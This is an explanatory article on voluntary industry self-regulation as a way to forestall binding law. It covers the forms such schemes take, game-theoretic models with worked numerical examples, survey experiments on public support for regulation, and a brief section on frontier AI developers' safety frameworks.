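# Voluntary industry self-regulation as a substitute for binding law

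## What does it mean for an industry to regulate itself in place of the law?

Industry self-regulation is an arrangement in which firms, rather than government, write the rules for their own conduct and often enforce them too. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, give as examples financial exchanges, the licensing of professionals, safety standards, controls on entertainment content, limits on advertising and voluntary cuts in pollution. Firms usually regulate themselves through a voluntary code, a set of rules they adopt, alone or together, without a legal duty to do so. They often adopt one in anticipation of a law. In the 1970s, Herbert Phillips, technical director of the American association of home appliance makers, said, "The alternative to government regulation is judicious self-regulation" (quoted in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998).

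Whether self-regulation forestalls binding law is a separate question, which economists and political scientists have studied extensively. They start from the background threat, meaning how likely a law is, and how severe it would be, if the firms do nothing. Voluntary action forestalls a law when it makes the law less likely, later or weaker than it would otherwise have been. This is difficult to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened to the law without the voluntary code.

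### The forms of self-regulation

Official definitions of self-regulation tend to cover only groups. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) reserves the term for groups of firms or whole sectors that agree to follow a set of rules or principles. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) similarly defines it as businesses, trade unions, non-governmental organisations or associations adopting common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves".

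The loosest form of self-regulation is a single firm's pledge. The firm announces what it will do, decides whether it has done it, and can change the terms whenever it likes. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) classes both these pledges and industry-wide codes as "unilateral commitments", because the firms alone set the targets and the provisions for compliance.

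An industry code binds a group of firms, usually through a trade association. A United Nations inventory that Börkey and Lévêque cite listed 88 environmental codes worldwide in 1998, half of them from the chemical industry. Most set qualitative aims rather than numerical targets and had no provisions for monitoring, reporting or sanctions. Such codes are open to free riding, in which a firm gets the political benefit of a code without bearing its cost. For example, if a code persuades a government not to legislate, firms that never signed it also avoid regulation.

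In a negotiated agreement, industry promises government that it will meet a target, and government generally promises not to introduce a new standard or tax unless industry misses it. Börkey and Lévêque report more than 300 such agreements in the European Union by the mid-1990s, about two thirds of them in Germany and the Netherlands. Dutch authorities signed a contract with each participating firm, enforceable in a civil court. German constitutional law did not allow the government to sign, so ministers took part in the negotiations and then acknowledged the result informally, for example at a press conference.

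In a public voluntary scheme, a public body writes the standard and each firm decides whether to join. The EU's eco-management and audit scheme, which began in 1993, lets a company advertise its participation once it has set up an environmental management system and passed an outside review. Some schemes put financial pressure on firms to join. Denmark charged industry a tax on carbon dioxide, and energy-intensive firms could either pay it in full or get a rebate by submitting to an energy audit and making the investments it identified as quickly profitable. A firm that broke its commitments owed the full tax and had to pay back what it had saved.

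Under co-regulation, a law sets the duty and a code written with industry sets out how to meet it. Under the 2003 EU agreement, a legislative act fixes the objectives and entrusts recognised parties in the field with meeting them. Those parties may conclude agreements on the practical arrangements, and the Commission checks the drafts against EU law and forwards them to the legislators. The act must also set out what happens if parties do not comply or their agreement fails. The 2003 agreement rules out both co-regulation and self-regulation wherever "fundamental rights or important political options are at stake", but what counts as an important political option is very much open to argument.

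A self-regulatory organisation is a standing body, funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers. According to FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024), it has more than 3,250 member firms, writes rules for them, examines them, and can order them to compensate investors. Its funding comes from members and other sources, not taxes. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, reviews and approves its rules, and people without material business ties to the industry hold most of the seats on its board. In *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, Hester Peirce calls it "Not Self-Regulation after All", because FINRA exercises considerable control over its members with the force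 of government behind it.

The forms of self-regulation overlap, and writers do not name them consistently. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a review for the British government, uses a scale from Bartle and Vass that ranks these forms by the strength of the state's role. At the weak end is "tacit" self-regulation, with no statutory backing and little explicit role for public authorities. Then come schemes that government encourages or endorses, schemes to which a parliament has devolved statutory powers, and bodies to which a public authority has delegated them. At the strong end, regulator and industry cooperate in administering a statute. Knowing who can rewrite a scheme's rules and what happens to a firm that ignores them is therefore more informative than knowing what the scheme is called.

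### Forestalling and federal preemption

A second confusing term causes more trouble because it concerns the central idea. Economists who study voluntary codes often say that a code "preempts" a law, meaning that it forestalls the law. Maxwell and colleagues use the verb this way, as do Lyon and Maxwell (2004) in the title *Preempting future regulations*.

American lawyers use "preemption" differently, to mean a national law overriding state laws. In *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) trace the doctrine to the clause of the US Constitution that makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress can override state law explicitly. Courts can also infer that Congress meant to, for instance where a company could not comply with both the federal and state rules, or where federal regulation of a field is so pervasive that it leaves no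 room for state rules.

Forestalling and preemption differ in who acts and how long the effect lasts. Firms forestall a law by acting before it exists, but the legislature can still pass it at any time. Preemption is an act of Congress, and it prevents states from enforcing conflicting laws while the federal law stands. An industry may well want both at once, offering a voluntary code in Washington while asking Congress to block the states, so it is useful to have separate words for them.

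### Three relations between a code and a law

An industry code can take the place of a rule that the government would otherwise have made. The OECD gives a fairly clear example from American telephone regulation. In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large mobile phone bill. The wireless industry's association responded by revising its consumer code, which from October 2011 provided for free alerts about voice, data and messaging use and about international roaming. The commission put its rulemaking on hold, reserved the right to resume if companies did not comply, and tracked their compliance on a public website. In the mid-1990s, after German industry associations pledged to cut greenhouse gas emissions, the federal government announced that it would not introduce two measures, one on the use of waste heat and one on energy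 audits. In both cases officials treated the industry's commitment as a reason to hold off, but this does not establish that the rules would otherwise have been adopted, or in what form.

A code can also work alongside a law. Co-regulation does this by design, but other arrangements have also depended on existing law. Under the Dutch agreements, a company drew up a plan to meet its share of the target, and the local licensing authority wrote the plan's contents into the company's ordinary licence. In Portugal, the government offered pulp and paper mills that were breaking existing environmental rules a timetable for complying, along with financial help. Mills that stayed out of the scheme faced fines.

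Finally, governments can write an existing voluntary practice into binding law, which is called codification. Governments can plan for this. Bryden et al. (2013), who reviewed 47 studies of voluntary agreements between government and business, found that governments may use the experience to help develop later legislation. By then, companies have shown which targets are feasible and which data they can share, and officials have had a chance to see where the voluntary version falls short.

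A code can stand in more than one of these relations to the law, as the American toy safety standard did. The toy industry's association developed it in 1976, and ASTM, a private standards organisation, later published it as standard F963. In 1988 a consumer group and the New York attorney general's office petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, for a binding rule on toys that hang across or attach to a baby's crib, because infants had strangled on them. The agency opened a proceeding in 1990 and voted to end it in October 1993.

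The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Strangulation Hazards Associated With Crib Toys* (1994) gives the reasons, chiefly a lack of evidence. The agency knew of 28 deaths in about twenty years, against some 50 million crib toys in use at any time, and concluded that it could not show an unreasonable risk. It also concluded that revisions to F963 then in preparation, including a limit on loops of cord, design guidelines for protrusions and better warning labels, would adequately address the hazards. If ASTM had already given the revisions final approval, the agency might have had to end the proceeding. The Federal Hazardous Substances Act allows industry to forestall a binding rule by developing or changing a voluntary standard after a proceeding opens, because the agency must then end the proceeding if the standard deals adequately with the risk and substantial compliance is likely.

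In 2008 Congress made the same standard, F963, mandatory. Toys made after February 10, 2009 have had to meet it, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidance for businesses. The current version includes a section on toys that attach to a crib or playpen, with labelling requirements for crib mobiles and crib gyms.

In 1993, F963 looked like a substitute for regulation, but by 2009 it looked like a first draft of it. A code can delay a law and then shape its text, and the shaping may matter more to the industry, since the eventual statute starts from wording the industry helped choose. It is harder to say how much F963 delayed anything. The agency thought its evidence was too weak for a rule, so the proceeding on crib toys could easily have ended the same way without a voluntary standard.

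### Other reasons for adopting a code

A firm that adopts a code is not necessarily trying to avoid a law. The OECD says the threat of regulation has frequently prompted self-regulation, but it also lists several other motives. A code can reassure customers or distinguish its members from less scrupulous competitors. It can set common standards that make it easier for new firms to enter a market, or harder if the established firms write the standards to suit themselves. Some codes come with training and shared services that small companies could not afford alone. Börkey and Lévêque observe that many environmental codes mainly publicise "no regrets" investments, which save enough energy and raw material to cover their own cost. A company would make those investments even without a regulator, although it may still hope for political credit.

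Accidents give companies another motive to regulate themselves. The public seldom distinguishes carefully between chemical companies, so an accident at one plant can damage the reputation of all the others, and each company has an interest in how its competitors behave. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1984, after a run of disasters that Börkey and Lévêque date to the early 1980s. Canadian firms also faced consumer boycotts, pressure from the towns around their plants and the prospect of new legislation. The programme adopted six codes of practice and, from 1993, inspections by four-person teams that included a member of the local community. The commitments had no legal force, but breaking them could count against a company if neighbours sued over a nuisance. This risk perhaps encouraged companies to comply with the programme more than it encouraged them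 to join.

French chemical companies adopted their version of the programme in 1990, when there had been no recent major accident and no law was threatening, so a code can appear even with almost no threat of legislation. But the French code was much weaker than the Canadian one. The association only recommended the codes of practice, companies reported on themselves, and Börkey and Lévêque expected little effect on pollution. They take the contrast as a sign of how much pressure from authorities and the public matters. The strictness of a code may therefore be a better indicator of the pressure on an industry than the code's existence. However, this comparison covers only two countries, and the Canadian pressure came from several directions at once, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to the fear of legislation.

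Much of the research on why companies join codes consists of interviews and surveys, and McEntaggart and colleagues caution that the motives companies state may not match their behaviour. Motives also vary with the structure of the industry. For example, peer pressure is more likely to lead companies to join a scheme when they are few, similar and closely connected.

### Frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few, similar and closely connected. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 several have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats these frameworks as a reference case of AI self-regulation, together with the commitments that companies made to the White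 House in 2023, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and the voluntary use of a risk management guide from the US standards agency NIST. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the developers' testing programmes and capability thresholds went beyond what any law required, but the developers also define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the commitments on their own. In a legislature, an opponent of a bill can cite a framework as proof that the companies already do what the bill would demand, and the bill's sponsor can copy from it. The policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) anticipated the sponsor's use. It judged that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for the most capable models, but that it might build the infrastructure that formal regulation would need.

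## When does it pay firms to restrain themselves before a law is passed?

Economists have built models of when firms would accept a cost that no law yet imposes on them. In most of these models, restraint attracts no customers and saves no money, so firms restrain themselves only because of the threat of a law. Nearly all the models concern pollution, and economists call firms' efforts to reduce it abatement, but the same reasoning applies to any improvement that the public wants and firms would rather not pay for.

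### Restraint, campaign, law

Maxwell and colleagues set out the basic case as a sequence of moves. Identical firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, if any. The public sees this and decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby, and the balance of their spending determines how much more pollution the law will require firms to cut. The firms then produce and compete under the resulting obligations.

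Before members of the public can lobby, they have to find out what the pollution does to them and which policies would help, and then agree on a strategy. This is a fixed organising cost, which they bear in addition to the cost of lobbying. Firms also pay to lobby, but Maxwell and colleagues set their organising cost at zero, because firms are few and can easily work out what a law would cost them.

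These costs make forestalling possible. A unit of abatement that firms volunteer is worth more to the public than a unit it has to fight for, so firms can often offer less than the law would require and still keep the public from campaigning. Let V be the voluntary amount and U(V) its value to the public. Let Z(V) be the total abatement that would follow a political fight starting from V, m(V) the public's spending on lobbying in that fight, and f its organising cost. The public stays out if

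U(V) ≥ U(Z(V)) − m(V) − f.

The firms also have to profit more from volunteering V than from volunteering nothing and fighting the law, after counting their own lobbying costs.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose each unit of abatement is worth 10 to the public and costs the firms 6. A law would require 8 units, and campaigning for it would cost the public 30, leaving it with 80 − 30 = 50. If the firms have already volunteered *a* units, the public gets 10*a* without campaigning, so a campaign is worthwhile only if 50 exceeds 10*a*. Five units are therefore enough to prevent a campaign. The firms pay 30 instead of the 48 that the law would have cost them, and the public gets 50 either way.

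The public gets three fewer units of abatement under the voluntary code than under the law, and it is no worse off only because it keeps the 30 it would have spent on the campaign. Each unit is worth 4 more than it costs, so the law's eight units produce a net gain of 32 and the code's five produce 20. The law would be better if campaigning were free. After the campaign is paid for, however, the law is worth only 2 to the public and the firms together, which is 18 less than the code, and the firms collect that entire difference.

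How strict the code is depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. In this example, the firms must volunteer 8 units, minus one for every 10 that a campaign costs. If a campaign costs 60, they volunteer 2 units. If it costs 80, they volunteer nothing, because the public would not campaign anyway. A strict code is therefore a sign that the public could easily campaign, which fits the contrast between the Canadian and French chemical industries.

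### When both sides gain

In the full model, the public can do better than break even. Once firms have voluntarily abated, the public has less reason to spend money lobbying for more, and the firms have more reason to resist, because each further unit costs them more than the last. A law would therefore add less abatement than if the firms had volunteered none. But Maxwell and colleagues show that, under a certain condition, this reduction is smaller than the amount the firms volunteered, so total abatement after a lobbying fight is higher. Since the public could now lobby from a better starting position, it will refrain only if the firms offer it more than it would have won had they volunteered nothing.

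The condition is that lobbying by one side does not greatly change how effective the other side's is. There is no general reason to expect such an effect to favour either side, and Maxwell and colleagues simply assume it is small.

In the example, suppose each volunteered unit would raise the total after a fight by 0.2 units. The firms must now volunteer 6.25 units to keep the public out. A fight would yield 9.25 units, worth 92.5, or 62.5 after subtracting the 30 for campaigning. The public gets the same 62.5 by staying out, up from 50 before. The firms pay 37.5, still less than 48.

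Making campaigns cheaper can then hurt both the firms and the public. If a campaign costs 20, the firms volunteer 7.5 units at a cost of 45, and the public gets 75. If it costs 10, the firms would have to volunteer 8.75 units at a cost of 52.5 to prevent a campaign. They do better to volunteer nothing and pay 48 under the law, while the public gets 80 minus the campaign's cost of 10, or 70. Maxwell and colleagues take this as a warning about government funding for consumer advocates, which American state agencies have provided in disputes over utility rates. But the warning applies only where organising is already cheap. In the same example, a subsidy that lowered the public's cost from 60 to 20 would triple what it gets, from 25 to 75.

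"Everyone gains" is also a limited claim, because Maxwell and colleagues compare the code with the law that lobbying would have produced. That law is itself too weak, since consumers are numerous and each has little reason to contribute to a campaign that benefits all of them. A code can leave both sides better off than this political outcome and still be further from the best level of abatement than the law would be.

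### Bargaining under a threat

Firms in this model make their offer alone, and the government promises nothing in return. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a negotiation instead. A regulator and a firm try to agree on a level of abatement, knowing that if they fail, a law will pass with probability *p*. Each compares the proposed agreement with what it can expect if the talks fail. An agreement may also cost the firm less to comply with than a law, because the firm has more choice in how to meet the target.

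In this example, the law would still require 8 units at a cost of 6 each, but its probability of passing, *p*, is 0.5, and a voluntary unit costs 5. Without an agreement, the firms expect to pay half of 48, or 24, so they accept any target up to 24/5 = 4.8 units. A regulator who weighs the public's benefit of 10 per unit against the firms' costs expects a net gain of 0.5 × 8 × (10 − 6) = 16 from pressing for the law. Each voluntary unit yields a net gain of 10 − 5 = 5, so the regulator accepts any target of at least 16/5 = 3.2 units. Any target between 3.2 and 4.8 suits both sides, and their bargaining power determines where they settle.

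Pressing for the law would produce 4 units of abatement on average, so an agreement in the lower half of this range produces less. At 3.2 units, the public gets 32 instead of an expected 40, and the firms save the 8 that the public loses. The regulator is indifferent between this agreement and pressing for the law because it counts the firms' money and the public's equally. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the public can reject a bad offer by campaigning, but in this model it depends on the regulator to bargain well.

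All the room for agreement in this example comes from the lower cost of voluntary abatement. If a voluntary unit also cost 6, both limits would be 4. In other models, the room comes from other sources, such as the effort a regulator saves by not having to push a bill through the legislature.

Segerson and Miceli find that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both the firm and the regulator, and that a more likely law generally means more abatement. In the example, the two sides settle between 0.64 and 0.96 units if the law has a one-in-ten chance, and between 5.12 and 7.68 if it has an eight-in-ten chance, because both limits of the range rise in proportion to *p*. If the law is likely enough, the two sides can reach the best level of abatement, but a regulator with little bargaining power may still settle for less.

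### Who pays for the code?

Maxwell and colleagues find that firms can forestall the law in fewer circumstances when they cannot coordinate than when the industry acts as one. If the other firms have all volunteered a lot, a single firm does better to contribute nothing and let the fight over legislation go ahead, because its competitors' restraint has already weakened the law that would follow. At lower levels of restraint, each firm contributes because it knows that the code would fail without its contribution. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favour letting competitors coordinate on abatement. As far as they know, American antitrust law does not forbid this, although it does forbid agreements on price and quantity.

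In that model, free riding makes every firm do less. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, ask what happens if some firms join a scheme and others stay out. They begin with two identical firms. Each earns 100 − (10 − e)², where e is its emissions, so each emits 10 units without intervention. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 to 16 and threatens a tax of 4 per unit unless the firms do so voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would emit 8 units and earn 64 after paying it.

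If both firms join the voluntary scheme, each emits 8 units and earns 96. If only one joins, it has to cut its emissions to 6 to meet the target for both, and it earns 84 while the other carries on as before and earns 100. Each firm would rather be the one that stays out. But the only volunteer has no reason to leave, because leaving would bring the tax and reduce its profit to 64. The stable result is therefore one volunteer and one free rider.

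By the same reasoning, when there are more firms, the group that forms is just large enough for its members to do at least as well as they would under the tax. Everybody stays because one departure would make the scheme collapse, whereas any member of a larger group could leave without bringing back the tax.

Free riding does no environmental harm in this model because the industry still meets its target, but it raises the cost of doing so. In the two-firm case, total profit before tax is 184 under the voluntary scheme and 192 under the tax, because under the scheme one firm makes expensive deep cuts while the other leaves cheap ones undone. Dawson and Segerson conclude that within their model a regulator would never prefer the scheme, although the industry always would. They note that the model leaves out possible advantages of a voluntary approach, such as less political resistance.

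Volunteering can be worthwhile despite free riders largely because the threatened law is a tax. Firms that avoid the tax save the payments, and this saving makes up for having to cut their emissions further than they would have under the tax. If the regulator could instead threaten an ideally designed rule that required no payment, the voluntary scheme would work only if every firm joined, and the industry would gain nothing from it. A scheme may also fail to start because each of the two firms waits for the other to act. This can happen if the target is 12 units instead of 16, since a single volunteer would have to cut its emissions to 2 and would earn 36, the same as under the tax. Segerson and Miceli also find that free riding can make an agreement less likely.

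### Lobbying against the threat

Segerson and Miceli treat the chance of a law as fixed, but firms can spend money to change it or to weaken the law itself. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models a legislator who cares about both social welfare and campaign contributions, and a polluter who offers contributions in return for a weaker law.

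Suppose the polluter's costs rise with the square of abatement, and the best level of abatement for society is 100. If the legislator gives welfare and contributions equal weight, lobbying lowers the legal requirement to 50. The polluter's contributions must make up for the lost welfare, and in this example they cost as much as the abatement. To avoid both costs, the polluter would accept a voluntary target of up to about 71. The regulator would accept anything above 50.

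Lobbying weakens the law, but because it is expensive, the polluter is willing to promise more than the law would require. Glachant finds that the agreement is always more efficient than the law as long as the polluter keeps its promise. An earlier version, *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003), also includes an environmental group that lobbies against the polluter, and the contest between them determines how likely a law is. In that version too, an agreement that improves welfare always emerges.

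The result is much less favourable when the polluter can break its promise. Almost all real agreements lack legal force, so the regulator's only sanction is to ask for the law after all, which takes time. A polluter may sign only to gain that time. In the first example, five units cost the firms 30 and the law would cost them 48. If the delay is long enough that the firms count the law's cost at half, breaking the promise costs them only 24, so they do better to sign and then do nothing.

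Whether an agreement is then better than a law depends on how patient the polluter is and how easily the legislature gives in to lobbying. A patient polluter worries about the future law, so an agreement works well when the legislature resists lobbying and the punishment would be severe. An agreement with an impatient polluter achieves little, because the polluter hardly worries about the future law. Glachant finds that even this agreement can be better than legislating if lobbying would have made the law weaker still.

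Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that public schemes offering companies technical help and good publicity may be weak instruments that governments use when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. Earlier models had treated these schemes as a cheaper alternative to regulation.

### Acting before the negotiation

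Firms can also volunteer some restraint before negotiating with the regulator. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, find that this can leave society worse off. In their model, the regulator has to work to get a law passed, for example by gathering evidence and persuading legislators, and it works harder when the law would bring a larger improvement. A firm that has already cut some of its pollution leaves less for the law to improve, so the regulator makes less effort and the law becomes less likely. Because the threat of a law is weaker, the firm can negotiate an easier target.

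A numerical example that satisfies their assumptions shows how large the effect can be. Suppose abatement *q* ranges from 0 to 1, social welfare is 2*q* − *q*², the firm's cost is *q*², and the regulator's cost of securing a probability *p* that the law passes is *p*². If the firm does nothing first, the regulator would aim for *p* = 0.5, and a regulator with all the bargaining power could obtain an agreement for abatement of 0.71. If the firm first volunteers about 0.36, *p* falls to 0.21 and total abatement under the agreement falls to 0.55.

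The table gives the resulting welfare, net of the regulator's effort, with the best possible outcome set at 100.

| Regulator's options | Firm waits | Firm restrains itself first |
|---|---|---|
| Can only seek a law | 25 | 63 |
| Can dictate the terms of an agreement | 91 | 80 |

When the regulator can only seek a law, a firm's early restraint benefits society. Although it makes the law less likely, it leaves some abatement in place if the bill fails and saves the regulator effort. When the regulator and the firm can negotiate an agreement, early restraint mostly improves the firm's bargaining position.

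A regulator with no bargaining power does worse. The firm has no need to restrain itself first, because it can expect easy terms anyway, and the agreement yields only 25. Society could have had 63 if the government had ruled out agreements from the start. Fleckinger and Glachant show more generally that such a ban raises welfare if the regulator's bargaining power is below a certain level and lowers it otherwise.

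Their result still holds when the firm can lobby against the bill, and they extend it to several firms that do not coordinate. It does not hold when the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is instead of how likely it is, because early restraint then has no effect on welfare. It also does not hold in a model by Lyon and Maxwell in which the government attempts a law before offering an agreement that comes with a subsidy. In that model, early restraint raises welfare. So whether a regulator should welcome an early code depends on how legislation works in the particular case and on what the government plans to do if the legislation fails.

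### Boycotts

Activists can put pressure on a firm without waiting for a legislature. In 1995, Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage facility. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 per cent, and the company gave in after two months. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) contrasts this with the long boycotts of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula, which produced no credible voluntary change but led governments to intervene. The paper models a firm, a regulator and an activist group, any of which can act at any time.

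One model starts with only a firm and a regulator. Both prefer self-regulation because public regulation brings paperwork for the firm and monitoring costs for the regulator. But the regulator will wait if it expects the firm to regulate itself soon, and the firm has no reason to do so if it expects the regulator to wait. In equilibrium, neither can be certain when the other will act. The firm is just likely enough to regulate itself that the regulator is willing to wait, and the regulator is just likely enough to step in that the firm is willing to regulate itself.

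Suppose the firm and the regulator both discount the future at 5 per cent a year, public regulation adds half to the firm's costs, and monitoring uses up half of the regulator's benefit. Egorov and Harstad's formulas then give an average wait of almost seven years before anyone acts, and the regulator has to step in two times out of three. If monitoring uses up four fifths of the benefit, the wait is about nine years and the regulator steps in almost nine times out of ten. A regulator with high costs is more likely to end up regulating because the firm takes advantage of its greater reluctance to act. On average, the delay cancels out the gains from self-regulation, so the regulator is no better off than if it had regulated on the first day.

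When a firm faces an activist but no regulator, a boycott hurts both sides and continues until one of them gives up. The firm may regulate itself to end the boycott or avoid one. If a regulator is also present, a boycott does not make the firm regulate itself any sooner, but activists continue it because it makes public regulation more likely. The option of self-regulation benefits activists when the government is absent but harms them when it is active, because the firm can use self-regulation to delay public regulation.

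In the published version of their paper, Egorov and Harstad (2017) suggest that their predictions fit the fact that the United States has more self-regulation and activism, while Europe has more public regulation. This is weak evidence, because many other differences between the two could produce the same pattern.

### What the favourable results assume

The favourable results depend on the public knowing what firms have done. Maxwell and colleagues assume that consumers cannot observe an individual firm's emissions but may see the combined effect of all firms' emissions, such as the air quality in Los Angeles. Consumers have much less evidence of what firms have done when a code covers rare accidents or invisible hazards.

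In the first example, the public might believe the firms have cut 5 units when they have cut only 2. It would then not campaign, and would get 20 instead of 50, while the firms would pay 12 instead of 48. Total welfare would be 8, compared with 2 under the law, because nobody would have paid for a campaign. Total welfare can therefore be higher than under the law even when firms have misled the public and left it worse off.

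Checking what firms do also costs money. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) point out in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* that theorists had neglected this cost for voluntary agreements. In the example, the code is worth 18 more than the law to the two sides together, so its advantage would disappear if checking compliance with it cost 18 more than enforcing the law.

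Firms must also be unable to go back on their promises. Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary abatement is binding, for example because a firm builds it into its production technology or sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it operates. Without something like this, they write, abatement has "no commitment value and thus no strategic effect". A published policy that a company can revise next year is much less binding than a rebuilt factory. If the company weakens the policy after campaigners have disbanded, they have to organise all over again.

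Finally, the threat must be credible and remain so after the firms have acted. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars consider voluntary approaches most likely to work when accompanied by a strong regulatory threat. But a regulator can seldom carry out the threat alone. Stahn (2025), in *Voluntary management of fisheries under the threat of uncertain legislation*, uses the scallop fishery in France's Bay of Saint-Brieuc as an example, and assumes that any threatened rule must get through an uncertain legislative process and will take effect only after an unpredictable delay. The threat Stahn designs combines a tax on fishing capacity with a temporary fishing ban, followed by tradable quotas. Fishers would be compensated financially for the ban, partly to make the rule socially acceptable.

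## Do voluntary codes reduce public and official demand for law?

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms prevent a law by voluntarily doing enough that the public no longer finds it worthwhile to campaign for one. In later experiments, researchers described a voluntary effort by one company or a whole industry to participants, then asked them whether the government should legislate. Some experiments found that voluntary action lowers support for a law, some that it raises support, and others that it makes almost no difference.

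The main evidence that voluntary codes can forestall law comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). In experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials, fairly modest voluntary efforts reduced all three groups' support for strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

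### What voters, activists and officials were asked

One group of activists was 2,374 members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation organisation, who answered in late 2013. The other was 1,722 people who had signed an online climate petition. The voters were 1,708 American adults, surveyed in April 2014 and weighted to match the population. For the officials, Malhotra and colleagues emailed random samples from a commercial directory of legislators, executives, civil servants and their staff. In 2015, 923 of 10,200 replied, and in 2016, 608 of 10,397 did.

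The supplement, *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), reproduces the survey questions. They covered six possible laws: bans on bluefin tuna sales, genetically modified foods, neonicotinoid insecticides, plastic food and drink containers, and wind turbines where birds might be at risk, plus a requirement that new cars travel at least 60 miles per gallon. Respondents read a short case for and against the law and gave their opinion. They then gave their opinion again, supposing that companies had voluntarily done something about the problem.

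Either all the companies or only half took part in this voluntary effort, which was either shallow or deep. Tuna companies stopped fishing in 20 per cent of the waters where bluefin live in the shallow version and 40 per cent in the deep version. Food companies used at least 30 per cent recycled content in their plastic containers in the shallow version and at least 70 per cent in the deep version. Makers of neonicotinoids offered farmers free training in both versions, and in the deep version they also refused to sell to farmers whose crops attract bees. After answering, each person considered a second scenario with the same depth but the other level of participation.

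Malhotra and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the strongest support for the law. Each activist answered questions about three issues. The table gives the range of average changes across the first, second and third issues they saw.

| Voluntary effort | Audubon affiliates | Petition signatories |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, deep | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 |
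| All companies, shallow | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 |
| Half the companies, deep | −2 to −3 | −1 |
| Half the companies, shallow | −1 to −3 | 0 to +1 |

These are large changes for people who care enough about the environment to join a conservation group or sign a petition. These activists responded more to deep efforts, but a shallow effort by the whole industry still had well over half the effect of a deep one. Voters and officials responded about equally to both, so an industry that cared only about those two groups would have little reason to offer more than the shallow version.

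The importance of participation is harder to explain by environmental benefit alone. If companies are of equal size, half of them avoiding 40 per cent of tuna waters should protect about as many fish as all of them avoiding 20 per cent. For wind turbines, the deep effort by half the companies would prevent 30 per cent of bird deaths, compared with 25 per cent for the shallow effort by all of them. Yet across the six issues, activists reacted far more to the shallow effort by all companies. Respondents may have seen the companies that stayed out as proof that a law was still needed.

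In Dawson and Segerson's model, a few firms can prevent a tax by cutting emissions voluntarily while the rest free ride, because the regulator cares only about total emissions. If the public also cares which firms take part, a code that only some join may fail politically even when it meets its target.

Part of the contrast comes from the order of the questions, though. The half-industry effort lowered Audubon affiliates' support by 3 to 6 points when they read about it first, but had almost no effect when they had just read about the whole industry doing the same thing. Participation still mattered without this comparison. In responses to the first scenario on the first issue, full participation lowered support by 10 or 11 points more than half participation did among Audubon affiliates, and by 10 to 18 points more among petition signatories.

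Each respondent saw only one level of depth per issue, so they could not compare shallow and deep commitments. Malhotra and colleagues considered 30 per cent recycled content shallow because several companies had already pledged that much or more, and 70 per cent deep because it went far beyond normal practice. Respondents were not told this, and a voter could easily have thought 30 per cent was impressive. The finding that voters ignore depth may therefore partly mean that they cannot recognise it. That would help an industry with a weak code just as much, at least until a critic explained the difference.

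Officials' views matter separately from voters' views, since the German federal government held back after industry made its climate pledge. But 76 per cent of the officials in the first sample worked in local government, and only 11 per cent, or about 100 people, worked in the US federal government. In the second sample the federal share was 6 per cent. Malhotra and colleagues found no substantial difference by level of government in the first sample. Still, local officials' views of a national tuna ban are only indirect evidence of how Congress would treat one.

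### When a company's example raises support

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In two studies, they examined how people respond when companies adopt politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry or selling cage-free eggs, and a legislature then considers making the practice compulsory. The companies' change might persuade people that the private sector has dealt with the problem, or it might alert them to a problem that needs a law. They found that corporate changes can increase support for legislation, and that the effect depends on a person's politics. They suggest that legislators use corporate endorsements to argue for a bill.

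The two papers covered different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues mostly paired a limited voluntary step with a ban, such as labels on genetically modified foods with a ban on selling them. Someone could reasonably consider the labels sufficient. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the voluntary practice itself. If a large restaurant chain has already switched to cage-free eggs, its example suggests the switch is affordable, and a law would mainly affect competitors that have not switched.

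The studies also differed in the number of companies involved. According to Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Dana and Nadler found that support rose moderately after individual firms made commitments, particularly among conservatives. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance goals.) To explain the conflicting results, Kim, Macey and Underhill ran two experiments on more than 2,800 Americans, using companies' actual publicity about their efforts.

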